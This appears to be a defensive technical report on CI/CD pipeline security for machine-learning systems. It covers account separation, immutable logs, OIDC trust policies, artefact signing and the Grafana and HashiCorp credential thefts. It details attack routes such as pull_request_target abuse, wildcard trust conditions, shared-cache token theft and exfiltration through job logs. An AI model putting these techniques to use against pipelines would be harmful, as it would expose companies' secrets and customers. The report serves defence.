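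The pipeline has to connect to several environments. AWS's four-step process relies on one shared CI/CD system with roles in all the accounts. Elsewhere, AWS suggests giving each application its own CI/CD account so that teams depend less on a central one. This would also improve security. In the example, an attacker who took over a shared CI/CD system might be able to use all 12 release roles, but taking over a single service's CI/CD account would give them only that service's role.

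Praetorian's *CI/CD Supply Chain Attacks for Data Exfiltration or Cloud Account Takeover* describes a fictional company that isolates its developers' builds and treats them as malicious. But one build server holds credentials for both staging and production, and it runs jobs from unreviewed branches. An attacker with one stolen developer login could therefore obtain those credentials.

Google Cloud reports a theft in which intruders crossed boundaries in a similar way. They obtained the token of a powerful CI/CD service account in a Kubernetes cluster. With it they got past the cluster's namespaces, which separate groups of applications, and found the password for a production database. They then changed customers' login details and withdrew cryptocurrency worth several million dollars. Separate accounts are a stronger barrier than namespaces, but only if the pipeline's identity doesn't have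 rights in all of them.

Companies often define their accounts, networks and roles in code, which creates a less obvious connection between environments. In Google Cloud's design, one infrastructure pipeline builds all three environments. Databricks employee marcelina describes the company's standard design as one repository with a branch for each of the three environments. This keeps the environments consistent and makes changes easy to review. However, anyone who can override the review may be able to add a role that connects two environments. If the infrastructure pipeline in the example could create roles in every account, an attacker who controlled it could reach all 56 resources.

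Google Cloud reduces this risk by having different people submit and approve infrastructure changes. A company can go further by keeping the code for its data and log accounts in separate repositories with different owners.

Monitoring tools also work across accounts, since a fault's cause may be in a different account from its effects. AWS describes an operations agent that compares deployment times in CI/CD accounts with problems in production, so it has to read records from both. Such a tool needs logs and metrics, but rarely the contents of a feature table.

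Outside suppliers often get more access than that. In January 2021, Wiz's *82% of companies unknowingly give 3rd parties access to all their cloud* reported that a quarter of the vendors it studied asked by default for AWS's general read-only policy, which can expose stored data. Datadog (2024) found that 10% of outside integrations could read all the data in an AWS account or take the account over. If each integration independently had a 10% chance of being that powerful, a company with ten would have a 65% chance of having at least one. Both Wiz and Datadog sell security products, and their figures are old, but the figures suggest that a company should check its suppliers' roles before relying on its account boundaries.

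A data perimeter, a set of rules about which identities and networks may access the company's data, can limit the damage when one of these connections exists. Google Cloud says a perimeter would have prevented the attackers in the 2025 GitHub-to-AWS break-in from using their stolen credentials to copy files or shut down servers. A perimeter would help less if the attacker's code ran on a company runner that the perimeter trusted. Perimeters also need consistent management, and Tafani-Dereeper (2025) reports in *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* that most organisations adopting them lack central control.

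### Logs in an account of their own

The log store in the example survives a compromise of the other accounts only if their administrators can't change it. AWS's *Security OU* recommends a separate account for security logs and backups, with storage that nobody can alter. AWS's Object Lock feature can stop people from deleting or overwriting a file for a set period. AWS can also check whether anyone has changed or deleted a log file since CloudTrail, its audit service, delivered it. This check only reveals tampering, so a company that needs to keep the evidence also needs Object Lock.

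CloudTrail can record activity across all of a company's accounts. AWS describes one design in which it says nobody working from an ordinary account can change or delete this company-wide record. The design also keeps the recording settings and the stored logs in separate accounts, so someone who stops the recording would need access to another account to erase earlier entries. But AWS warns that its ready-made policy for full control of CloudTrail lets people turn off important auditing, so very few people should have it.

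Google Cloud sends logs from every project to a central one. Customers can't turn off the logs of administrative changes, but locking the stored copies is optional. A company could therefore keep those copies in a separate log project whose administrators can still delete them.

These logs may also miss a theft. Google Cloud's design leaves out records of who read which data because they can be large and expensive. AWS's company-wide record always includes administrative actions, but it includes access to individual files in S3 only if customers turn that on. With such settings, the company in the example might see that someone had changed a serving role's permissions but not that the role had then copied four feature tables. The company should log reads of the lake and the feature tables, even if it doesn't log reads elsewhere.

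An append-only log can still contain false entries or gaps if an attacker controls the endpoint that writes to it. The company needs an alert for missing records and should compare the endpoint's logs with the cloud provider's own. Google Cloud offers sample code that searches the central logs every 15 minutes for events such as changes to the logging settings.

The backups needed to repair altered data can also have their own account. AWS's guide to grouping accounts describes a backup account for severe disasters, ideally with no users in common with the normal environment. It recommends locking the backups for at least 14 days. Backups of training data may need a much longer lock, since false records can go unnoticed for months.

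### What separation costs

Customers have told AWS that building their own machine-learning platform on SageMaker, with suitable security and controls, takes specialist knowledge and up to 12 months. The number of accounts helps to explain why. If the company in the example had four teams, AWS's design would give them 12 accounts for development, testing and production. Shared accounts for data, features, pipelines, monitoring, networks and security would bring the total to about 24, or two for every endpoint. Each account needs permissions, network settings and logging, although the company can automate much of this work. Each account also has its own bill, so the company can see what each team spends.

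Promoting code means paying to train the model more than once. Databricks suggests using less data or fewer training steps in staging, which saves money but makes the test less realistic. More detailed logs also cost more. According to AWS, administrative actions typically make up about 5% of the events that CloudTrail can record, so a company that recorded everything would store roughly 20 times as many events as one that recorded only administrative actions. Google Cloud's design keeps only half of its network traffic records to save money, so records that an investigator later needs may be missing.

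AWS says its full design is most useful to large, experienced or regulated companies. A smaller company could start with separate accounts for development, production, data, pipelines and logs, plus the management account. In the example, those accounts would reduce the test job's reach from 56 resources to none, under the same assumptions. The company would still need 12 release roles and 12 serving roles to stop one service's release job from affecting the others. Separate production accounts for each team would add protection if someone later gave one of those roles too many permissions.

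## Narrow credentials and signed artefacts for each pipeline job

Twelve release roles limit what an attacker can reach only if each release job can assume its own role and no other. Many companies store a permanent key for each role as a GitHub secret, and any job that receives the key can copy it. In the GhostAction campaign of September 2025, attackers added malicious workflow files to 817 repositories and stole 3,325 secrets, according to the security company Elastic.

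Identity federation replaces the stored key with temporary credentials. The company breached in 2025 used it, through OpenID Connect, to connect GitHub to AWS.

### How a job gets a temporary role

For the fraud company's deploy job, the exchange works like this:

1. An administrator registers GitHub with AWS as an identity provider and creates a role. One policy lists what the role may do, and a separate trust policy lists who may take it on.
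2. The job asks GitHub for an identity token. GitHub issues one only if the workflow file gives the job permission to request it.
3. The token contains signed statements about the job, called claims. GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* lists more than 20, including the repository, the branch, the event that started the job and the environment. An environment here is a named deployment target, such as "production", with its own approval rules.
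4. The job sends the token to AWS and names the role it wants.
5. AWS checks GitHub's signature and compares the claims with the trust policy.
6. If they match, AWS returns temporary credentials, which last an hour by default.

The two claims that matter most in step 5 are the audience, which names the service the token is for, and the subject, which combines the repository with a branch or environment. trackr.live's *A Wildcard in Your OIDC Trust Policy Trusts Every Repo* points out that AWS customers generally use the same audience, so of the two, only the subject can distinguish one company's jobs from another's.

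### A good trust condition and an overbroad one

A good condition for the deploy role would accept only jobs from the fraud endpoint's repository that use its production environment. The company would also set GitHub to let only the protected main branch deploy to that environment.

A condition that accepts any job from any repository in the company's GitHub organisation is too broad. BoostSecurity's *Weak GitHub OIDC Claim Verification* explains that anyone who can write to one repository could then run a job that takes on the role. An engineer who maintains only the company's public documentation, or someone who had stolen that engineer's token, could replace the fraud model.

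An example in GitHub's instructions for AWS falls between the two, accepting any branch, pull request or environment in one repository. That may be fine for a role that reads test data, but it's too broad for the deploy role, because an attacker with write access could create a new branch and assume the role from there before anyone reviews the code.

Some companies have left out the subject condition. Wiz's *Avoiding mistakes with AWS OIDC integration conditions* reports that in 2023 several research teams found AWS roles that any GitHub user could assume. According to trackr.live, Datadog counted over 500 roles, in more than 275 AWS accounts, with a missing or wildcard subject. Without knowing how many roles Datadog checked, we can conclude only that the mistake was not rare. AWS now seems to block GitHub roles that have no subject condition, since it refused when Classmethod tried to create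 one. But AWS still accepts patterns, so an administrator can write one that matches far too much.

The good condition can't check the branch, because GitHub's default subject for a job that uses an environment names the environment and omits the branch. The restriction to the main branch exists only in GitHub's settings, where an organisation owner can remove it, as the attacker did with LiteLLM's branch restrictions in October. GitHub lets companies add other claims to the subject, such as the path of a reusable workflow, which is a job definition that several repositories share. AWS could then accept only jobs that run the approved deployment workflow. If that workflow belongs to a different GitHub organisation, an owner of the services' organisation can't rewrite it, though they may still be able to change its inputs.

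*Sub:jugation* (Skverer, 2026) describes how an attacker could register an abandoned account or repository name and match a trust condition that a company had written for the previous owner. Repositories created after 15 July 2026 have permanent ID numbers in their subjects, which prevents this. Older repositories keep the name-only format unless the company opts in, renames them or transfers them. After any of these changes, the company has to update its trust conditions, or AWS will reject the company's jobs.

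GitHub has also begun to separate permission to write code from permission to run workflows (Smith, 2026, *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI*). Administrators can now let the documentation engineer edit files without being able to start a job that requests an AWS role.

### Permissions for four jobs

The trust policy specifies who can assume the role, and they can do only as much harm as its permissions allow. The table shows one possible set of permissions for the fraud company.

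| Job | Who can take on the role | May read | May change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Nobody, because the job has no cloud role | Source code, made-up records | Test results |
| Training | The approved training workflow on the main branch | This model's training data and offline features | New model versions, which still need approval |
| Deployment | Jobs in the production environment of the endpoint's repository | Approved versions of this model | The version that this endpoint runs |
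| Feature-writing | The main branch of the feature repository | Cleaned payment records | The feature tables that this job computes |

The training job can't approve its own model, and the deployment job can't read the data lake. No job can change the alert rules or the stored logs, which are controlled by separate identities. If AWS runs the training as a separate service, the GitHub job needs permission only to start it. But then the company has to set in advance which code and which role the training uses, because someone who can choose both can use all the training role's permissions.

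The company should also let the deployment job attach only its endpoint's serving role, because a job that can attach any role could pick the most powerful one in the account. The job shouldn't be able to create roles either, since the attackers in the 2025 break-in became administrators that way. Google Cloud advises letting such a job update existing infrastructure but not create new infrastructure. Anyone who needs to create a role should get temporary permission after a second person approves it.

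The workflow file should also limit permissions. Elastic recommends starting each workflow with no permissions on GitHub's token and adding them job by job. Stephane Robert's blog likewise advises granting permission to request an identity token only to jobs that need a cloud role. The test job above would then have no identity token to send to AWS, even if the trust policy were carelessly written.

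Changes to these files deserve close review. Elastic has released a free tool that uses fixed patterns and a language model to flag suspicious changes. Its test suite has 19 malicious examples and only four harmless ones, so it gives little evidence of how many false alarms a busy team would get.

### Malicious code inside an authorised job

Federation identifies the job but can't distinguish between the programs running in it. If the deployment job installs a compromised package, AWS grants the package's request for the role because it comes from the right repository and environment. Unit 42 lists three main threats to these systems: malicious code in a pipeline combined with permissive federation, loose trust policies, and claims whose values a user can control. Mandiant's September 2026 guidance also warns that attackers no longer rely only on stolen permanent credentials.

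The stolen role credentials can outlast the job. If a deployment takes four minutes and the credentials last an hour, a thief can use them for up to 56 minutes after the job ends. The company can shorten the session to 15 minutes, the minimum AWS allows. This helps against someone who collects credentials and tries them later, but automated malware can act in seconds and can get new credentials each time the job runs.

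The company can reduce the harm by keeping unnecessary code out of the job. Its deployment job could receive a finished image, check the hash and update the endpoint, without installing packages or running a scanner. Elastic also suggests giving each secret only to the step that needs it. That's worth doing, but steps on one runner are poorly protected from each other. In March 2025 an attacker altered tj-actions/changed-files, a component that lists which files a change affects. According to Moazen and colleagues, the altered component read credentials from the memory of the runner's main process and printed them in the job's log, affecting an estimated 23,000 repositories. A malicious step can also alter a file that a later step will use.

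Separate jobs on fresh runners are a stronger barrier, provided they don't share a cache. A talk at an OWASP conference in November 2026 described how attackers can use shared caches to reach another job and take its identity tokens (OWASP, 2026). Separate jobs take more work to maintain, because developers have to pass data between them explicitly.

Moazen and colleagues offer an alternative called Granite, a modified runner that enforces permissions for each step. It blocked all ten attacks they tried and made steps about 8% slower on average. But Granite controls only GitHub's own token, so a malicious step could still misuse a cloud role.

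Restricting outbound traffic makes it harder to send stolen secrets to an attacker. *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026), guidance that Google and Mandiant published in July, recommends single-use runners in a network that blocks connections to unapproved addresses. In a blog post, Robert calls this the most forgotten layer of protection.

A list of approved addresses has limits, though, because a deployment job has to reach GitHub and AWS. The malware in the 2025 break-in uploaded the developer's token to a public GitHub repository, and the tj-actions attacker needed only the job's log. A filter that allows all of AWS would also let malware copy files to the attacker's own AWS storage. The company therefore has to restrict which accounts and repositories a job can write to, as well as which domains it can reach. Malware could still replace the fraud model under these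 restrictions, because doing so doesn't require sending anything out.

Separate roles for each service limit what one infected job can change. Cloud Security Alliance uses the term "build god" credential for one that all pipelines share. Suppose all 12 of the company's release jobs use the same deployment component, and an attacker alters it. With a shared role, the first job to run would expose all 12 endpoints, whereas with separate roles the attacker has to wait for each job to run. If every service releases once a week, evenly spread, and the company removes the component after a day, the attacker will probably have reached about two endpoints (12 ÷ 7 ≈ 1.7). After a week the attacker would have reached all 12, so separate roles mainly give the company more time to notice the attack.

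People's credentials still matter in this design. Mandiant's September guidance describes attackers who target developers' machines and code editors to steal tokens and active sessions. With a developer's token, an attacker may be able to start an authorised job without stealing a cloud key. Vanderlee and Carrera suggest that personal tokens expire within seven days and that automated systems never use them. LiteLLM's agent platform would not have met the second recommendation, because it held an organisation owner's token.

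### How common excess permissions are

*Characterizing the Security of GitHub CI Workflows* (Koishybayev et al., 2022) is the best-known early study. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (Abrokwah and Ghaleb, 2025) examines how well public Java, Python and C++ projects follow recommended practice. The current version of Moazen and colleagues' study uses data from October 2026.

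| Study | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Koishybayev and colleagues | 447,238 workflows | 99.8% could write to the repository when they should have had read-only access |
| Abrokwah and Ghaleb | About 380 workflows, from a collection of 27,863 | 71.2% did not set any permissions |
| Moazen and colleagues, from workflow files | 12,915 jobs | 46.3% gave a step a permission that only another step needed |
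| Moazen and colleagues, from running the jobs | 39 jobs | 38 had at least one step with a permission it did not use |

Each study counted something different, so the falling percentages are not evidence of progress. The 99.8% reflects GitHub's old default, which gave write access to any workflow that didn't specify narrower permissions. *Automatic Security Assessment of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2022) notes that administrators could already choose a restricted default, which GitHub made standard for new repositories in 2023. A workflow that declares no permissions, like most of those in Abrokwah and Ghaleb's sample, may therefore be safe or overprivileged depending on its repository's default.

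The 46.3% is an underestimate in one respect, because its denominator includes jobs that Moazen and colleagues couldn't assess and jobs they counted as having a single step, which can't be overprivileged by their definition. Among the 6,175 jobs with several steps that they could assess, 97% were overprivileged. But much of the excess privilege was harmless. Of 39 jobs they ran, 38 were overprivileged, but only 14 were when they ignored three kinds of read access that anyone has to a public repository.

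Write access is the more serious problem. In 42 overprivileged jobs from 20 popular repositories, an average of six steps could write to something that only one of them needed to change.

None of these studies covers cloud roles, so a job could look safe in any of them even if its role can delete the data lake. Datadog's 500 roles come closest to a cloud measurement, but they concern who could take on a role, not what the role could do.

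A company can identify excess permissions by comparing those each role has with those it has used. Google Cloud offers a tool that does this for pipeline accounts. Someone still has to check the results, because a role may need some permissions only in an emergency, such as the right to restore an earlier model.

### Hashes, signatures and provenance records

Narrow roles close credential paths, but an altered package or model can still travel along an artefact path to systems the attacker cannot sign in to. Three checks can catch some of these alterations.

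A hash is a short value computed from a file's contents. Changing even one byte produces a different hash, so a company that recorded the hash of an approved model can tell whether the endpoint is about to load the same file. The company has to store the recorded hash where the attacker can't change it.

A signature connects the hash to an identity. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the file hasn't changed since. A provenance record also identifies the pipeline that built the file and usually the source code it was built from.

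Signing increasingly depends on the same identity tokens as federation. In *Ship fast, but guard faster*, Schneider (2026) recommends Sigstore, a free service that exchanges a job's identity token for a short-lived signing certificate, much like the one LiteLLM's release job has received since November. But malicious code that can request the job's token may be able to sign the artefacts it produces as well as take on the job's cloud role. The OWASP talk described attackers who inject malicious code that then carries valid provenance signatures.

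Vanderlee and Carrera describe provenance as signed evidence that nobody has tampered with the code and that it comes from a verified source. The claim about tampering is too strong, since the pipeline may have built the package from altered code.

### What SLSA levels mean

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for judging how far to trust a provenance record. Google started it, and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a non-profit collaboration under the Linux Foundation, now maintains it. Its build levels add requirements in turn:

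- **Level 1:** The build produces a provenance record, which may be unsigned and easy to forge.
- **Level 2:** A hosted build service creates and signs the record, so a developer can't simply write one on a laptop.
- **Level 3:** The build service also prevents builds from influencing one another, and keeps the signing key away from the build's own steps.

Level 3 would rule out the kind of shared cache that lets one job alter another's build. It makes the record hard to forge, but it doesn't certify that the code is safe or guarantee a complete list of everything the build downloaded. A level 3 record could therefore leave out the repository that supplied the source code. A customer would have needed that information about LiteLLM's malicious release, which carried a genuine signature.

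SLSA has a separate set of levels for source code, and the highest requires a second person to review changes. This rule has the same weakness as LiteLLM's two-person approval.

### Signing a model

A model is usually a folder of files containing the weights, split into several parts, plus settings and sometimes code. OpenSSF's Model Signing project, which reached version 1.0 in April 2025, computes a hash for each file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. Verification fails if someone changes, adds or removes a file that the signature covers. Signing only the weights would miss an altered settings file, which might change the model's answers or make the endpoint run code.

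The endpoint has to make this check when it loads the model. If the company checks only when a model enters the registry, an attacker who can write to the registry's storage could replace the files afterwards, as IBM's team did with SageMaker. The endpoint also needs the hash of the version the company approved. Otherwise an attacker could put back an old model with a known weakness, and its signature would still be valid.

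| Alteration | Hash of the approved file | Signature | Provenance record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone replaces the file after release | Detects it | Detects it | Detects it |
| Someone puts back an old signed version | Detects it | Misses it | Detects it if the company checks the version |
| Someone builds a package elsewhere and uploads it with a stolen token | Protects only customers who stay on an earlier version | Detects it, unless the thief can also sign | Detects it if customers require a record from the genuine pipeline |
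| The genuine pipeline uses the wrong source repository | Misses it in a new release | Misses it | Detects it only if the record names that repository |
| A compromised tool alters the genuine build | Misses it | Misses it | Usually misses it |
| Someone alters the training data before an approved run | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it, but may identify the data version |
| Someone alters live features | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

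The hash in the table protects customers only from changes made after someone approved the file. If the file was already malicious, the hash will still match. Signatures and provenance records have the same limit, because they establish who made the file and how, and an authorised job can make a harmful one. These checks don't cover the last row, because changing a live feature leaves the model file untouched.

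For ordinary software, a company can go further by building the same source code twice, in two systems that share no tools or credentials. If the build is designed to give identical results, different hashes mean something has altered one of the builds. This would expose a compromised build tool, but not malicious code that reviewers had already accepted.

Training rarely produces exactly the same weights twice, so the fraud company can't compare two models by their hashes. It could instead train a second model in a separate account and compare the two models' scores on payments with known outcomes. Those payments and the second model's training data would have to come from the bank's original records, because two models trained on the same altered data lake would probably produce similar scores.

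## Grafana Labs and HashiCorp: pipeline thefts reported as contained

Grafana Labs and HashiCorp both had credentials stolen from their pipelines, and both reported that the theft was contained. Grafana Labs makes software for monitoring other systems. HashiCorp, which IBM owns, makes Terraform and the secrets store Vault. Neither company has described an effect on machine-learning systems, but their accounts give some evidence of what stops a pipeline theft from spreading.

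### The decoy key at Grafana Labs

Grafana discovered the theft on 26 April 2025. Its first announcement, *Grafana security update* (Grafana Labs, 2025), published on 28 April, traced the theft to a GitHub workflow that the company had recently enabled. The workflow used pull_request_target, the same trigger that an attacker later exploited at Trivy. The attacker copied a Grafana repository and gave a branch a name that the workflow treated as a command. This let the attacker run code in the job and collect its environment variables, which included credentials.

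The attacker then deleted the copied repository, the pull requests and the records of the workflow runs. But one of the stolen secrets was a decoy AWS key, one of thousands of canary tokens that Grafana had planted. These are similar to the honeytokens that GitGuardian recommends. The attacker ran TruffleHog to see which stolen secrets worked, as the European Commission's attackers did a year later. When TruffleHog tried the decoy key, Grafana's security team received an alert.

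Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025) explains why the type and placement of decoys mattered. TruffleHog recognises some free decoys without contacting AWS, so they would have raised no alert. Grafana had paid for a type that TruffleHog doesn't recognise. It had also put different decoys in its organisation-level and repository-level GitHub secrets, so the team could identify the attacker's entry point from the alert.

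Grafana says it contained the intrusion within minutes, partly because engineers in other time zones were awake. It shut off credentials and automated jobs and paused all deployments. The pause also covered its website, so staff had to post the announcement by hand. Grafana resumed deployments after replacing all its credentials and scanning its repositories with new security tools.

Those minutes are counted from the alert, so if the attacker had waited a week to test the stolen secrets, Grafana might not have known about the theft for a week. An attacker who recognises a useful token and uses it directly may never use a decoy. Grafana also warns that decoys are useless while their monitoring is down, and that some of its own staff set them off by accident.

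### What the first attacker reached

Grafana finished its investigation on 12 May. In a second *Grafana security update* (2025), published four days later, it reported no changes to its code, no access to production systems and no exposure of customer data. Investigators had checked every commit in its public and private repositories, audited every workflow and verified its containers. These checks are good evidence against tampering, because altered code usually leaves a trace in a repository's history, but it is harder to establish what an attacker has read.

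Accounts differ on what the attacker read. The May review mentions some credentials and one repository of tools, while Grafana's August article on decoys mentions secrets in five public repositories. Wiz's *Grafana GitHub action attempted supply chain attack* says the attacker used stolen credentials to enter four private repositories. These statements could all be true, since a job in a public repository may hold a token for a private one. But the May review also calls the exposed credentials "inactive". If Wiz is right, some of them worked at first, and "inactive" describes them after Grafana revoked them.

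Fast detection best explains the limited harm. Wiz thinks the attacker was collecting credentials for later use, and notes that such attackers often return after days or weeks. If so, Grafana would have revoked the credentials before anyone tried to enter production with them, and the attack can't show how strong the boundary around production was.

The review lists several Grafana projects as still under way, including moving credentials to dedicated vaults, restricting tokens, and separating the company's open-source GitHub organisation from its private repositories.

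### A missed credential in 2026

A year later, Grafana had a more serious theft that began with malicious packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. On 11 May 2026, malicious code ran on Grafana's self-hosted runners and leaked credentials. Grafana noticed the activity that day and quickly replaced many tokens but missed one. It later acknowledged that the attackers had compromised a workflow it had originally judged unaffected.

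According to Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), the attacker made a malicious commit through one of Grafana's automated accounts on 14 May and began copying repositories about six hours later. Grafana's security team learned of the theft from a ransom demand on 16 May, 43 hours after the copying began. By then the attacker had copied the entire collection of repositories, which included private code, internal operational information and business contacts' email addresses. Grafana refused to pay the ransom.

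The review mentions no decoy alert, possibly because the attacker already had a token that could copy everything and didn't need to test others.

Grafana found no access to customers' production systems. It hired Mandiant, which found "no evidence of code tampering or repository poisoning" in Grafana's public organisations or in the production repositories that supply users. Grafana's own statement that nobody altered its codebase is broader, and is hard to reconcile with the timeline, which lists the malicious commit on 14 May and the reversal of the attacker's changes three days later. Mandiant's finding doesn't rule out changes in other repositories. Its investigators searched Grafana's logs, so they couldn't have found actions that weren't logged.

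Separation between GitHub and production may have helped contain the Grafana theft. The attacker had about two days and all of Grafana's source code, yet there is no sign that they moved into production. However, someone planning to demand a ransom for the code might not have tried to.

One credential gave access to everything Grafana had on GitHub. In May 2025 Grafana listed separating its public and private repositories as ongoing work, and in June 2026 it said it had "started" dividing its GitHub organisations. If it had finished the division, with different credentials on each side, the attacker might not have reached the private repositories. Grafana has introduced a service that gives each job short-lived credentials with narrow access, and it required repositories to switch to this service before it lifted its freeze on code changes.

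### How the HashiCorp theft worked

A malicious HashiCorp release could do serious damage to a company that runs machine learning, because jobs that build cloud systems with Terraform often have broad permissions. Terraform manages services such as AWS through plug-ins called providers. In the earlier example, a malicious provider running in the infrastructure pipeline could have reached all 56 production resources.

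On 5 December 2026 an attacker used two of HashiCorp's automated GitHub accounts to add secret-stealing code to 12 repositories, including those for Vault and the main Terraform providers. One account normally helped release Vault, and the other copied documentation. Singh (2026), in *Two HashiCorp Bots Pushed Secret-Stealing Code to 12 Repositories*, explains that nobody had to merge the code, because both accounts had write access and could create a branch and start a job that received the repository's secrets. The attacker deleted each branch within minutes. Rules protecting the main branch did not stop the attack, just as they had not in the PyTorch test or at LiteLLM in October.

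When some attempts to send secrets to an outside server failed, the attacker wrote the secrets to downloadable files attached to the jobs, and later to job logs. As in the tj-actions attack, filtering the runners' outbound traffic would not have stopped this.

Aikido's *Stolen HashiCorp release keys put Terraform and Vault users at risk* reports that credentials left the pipelines of at least six repositories. Singh applies a stricter test, counting only repositories whose logs contain a reply from the attacker's server, and finds four, two of which are not among Aikido's six. In a fifth repository, the Google Cloud provider's, the jobs packed release and signing credentials into downloadable files. GitHub doesn't show who downloaded such files, so it is unclear whether the attacker collected them before they expired.

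According to Aikido, the exposed credentials appear to include release keys, several GitHub tokens, a Terraform Registry token, and credentials for Signore, HashiCorp's signing service. Aikido concluded that these were enough to build, sign and publish a release (gHale, 2026, *HashiCorp Holds Releases after Signing Credentials Stolen*). Another token might have let the attacker change download links and installation instructions on HashiCorp's developer website.

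### What HashiCorp has ruled out

HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2026-64* (2026), a bulletin of 7 December, says the company identified the activity on the day it happened. HashiCorp restricted new releases while it replaced affected credentials and checked its software. It had found no evidence "to date" that anyone had compromised a published community or enterprise release. It advised customers to pin their Terraform providers and temporarily avoid automated upgrades. The freeze protects customers from a malicious release but also delays their security fixes.

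HashiCorp gave more detail the next day, according to *HashiCorp CI Compromise* (Bisi, 2026). It had found no evidence that the attacker obtained its main signing key, and had found no successful unauthorised signing of a release between 4 and 8 December. The Vault programs it had checked were intact. It was still examining other credentials, releases and providers.

HashiCorp's finding about the key could be true even if Signore's credentials were stolen. Someone with those credentials may be able to have the service sign a file, but HashiCorp can end that access by revoking them. An attacker with a copy of the key could sign files on any machine until customers stopped trusting the key, which would be harder to repair. The finding rules out that second problem, at least on the evidence so far. It doesn't settle what the attacker could do with the release keys on Aikido's list.

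Oliver Smith, a malware researcher at Aikido, thinks the theft was the middle of a larger intrusion. In Otto (2026), *HashiCorp restricts new software releases after credential theft in its build systems*, Smith says the attacker must have taken over the automated accounts earlier and probably used the stolen credentials beyond GitHub. The earlier takeover is hard to dispute, since the attacker already controlled both accounts at the start of the public record. The use of credentials beyond GitHub is a prediction based on how such attacks usually continue.

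HashiCorp's bulletin gives Smith's view some support. It lists a domain and two network addresses that don't appear in Aikido's report, so HashiCorp may have seen activity that outsiders could not. But the bulletin doesn't explain what role the domain and addresses played. If the attacker had access before 4 December, the reported check for unauthorised signing would also have started too late to cover the whole period of access.

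Some barriers did stop the attacker:

| Attempt | Result | What it says about the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Run code on new branches | GitHub held some runs as suspicious, but others went ahead | The automatic hold introduced in 2026 helped but was not enough |
| Connect to HashiCorp's internal secrets server | The server refused GitHub's hosted runners | A network boundary held |
| Take on HashiCorp's AWS roles | AWS refused | The trust policies probably did not accept these jobs |
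| Sign a release | HashiCorp found no unauthorised success | The attacker may have failed, run out of time or never tried |

The refusals are better evidence for separation and narrow trust policies than anything in Grafana's accounts, because in this case an attacker is known to have tried to get access. They don't show that the secrets server or AWS accounts stayed safe afterwards, since the attacker had taken other credentials.

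HashiCorp's quick response may have prevented a malicious release, but the attacker had already taken some secrets. The attacker's intentions are unknown. The investigation was still open as of 9 December, so it was too early to call the theft contained.

### Why the known cases cannot measure a control

Several things limited the harm in these incidents, and the evidence for each differs from case to case.

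| Possible limit | Grafana, 2025 | Grafana, 2026 | HashiCorp, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | Production boundary apparently untested | May have protected production, but no attempt is known | Secrets server refused connections |
| Narrow permissions | Little evidence | Failed inside GitHub, where one credential opened every repository | AWS refused its roles, but write access to the code was enough to steal secrets |
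| Fast detection | Strong evidence, from the decoy alert | Missed the copying for 43 hours | Found the same day, after secrets had left |
| Attacker's choice | Probably collecting credentials for later | Chose to demand a ransom for code | Unknown |

Even a clear success is weak evidence of how often a control works, because the control can affect which incidents become public. Suppose attackers steal pipeline secrets from 100 companies that use decoys. The attacker tests a decoy at 30 of them, and those companies stop the attack and report it. The decoys raise no alert at the other 70, and only ten of those thefts become public. Anyone studying the 40 public cases would conclude that decoys catch 75% of thefts (30 ÷ 40), when the true figure is 30%.

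Three cases are also weak evidence that a barrier works. A barrier that fails half the time still has a one in eight chance of holding three times in a row (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125), assuming all three attackers tried to cross it. If only one did, the record contains only one test of the barrier.

Companies have the best access to evidence about their own breaches, but they also have a reason to reassure customers. Their statements may be accurate and still cover less than readers assume. For example, HashiCorp's statement about published releases doesn't cover what the attacker may have read in its internal systems. Initial findings can also be wrong, as Grafana's were about the missed workflow and LiteLLM's were in October.

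Outsiders could check parts of HashiCorp's account because the attack ran in public repositories with public logs. A company that trains models on customer data will usually keep its pipelines private, so outsiders would have little more than the company's own statement to rely on.

Uncertainty about what an attacker reached also affects which credentials a company should replace. HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2023-01* (2023), its response to a breach at CircleCI, describes rotating every secret stored in or connected to that service, including signing keys, although HashiCorp had found no unauthorised access to its own systems. This takes more work than replacing only the secrets known to be exposed, but it doesn't depend on judging correctly which workflows an attacker reached. In 2026, Grafana misjudged one workflow, which allowed an attacker to copy all its code.

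A company can get better evidence by testing its own controls. It could give a security team the credentials from one pipeline job and ask them to try to reach production, then repeat the test in a copy of the system with one control removed. Comparing the results would show how much that control helps against that team's methods, though a different attacker might find another route. To test decoys, Grafana recommends setting off a few after planting them and checking that the alerts reach someone who can respond.
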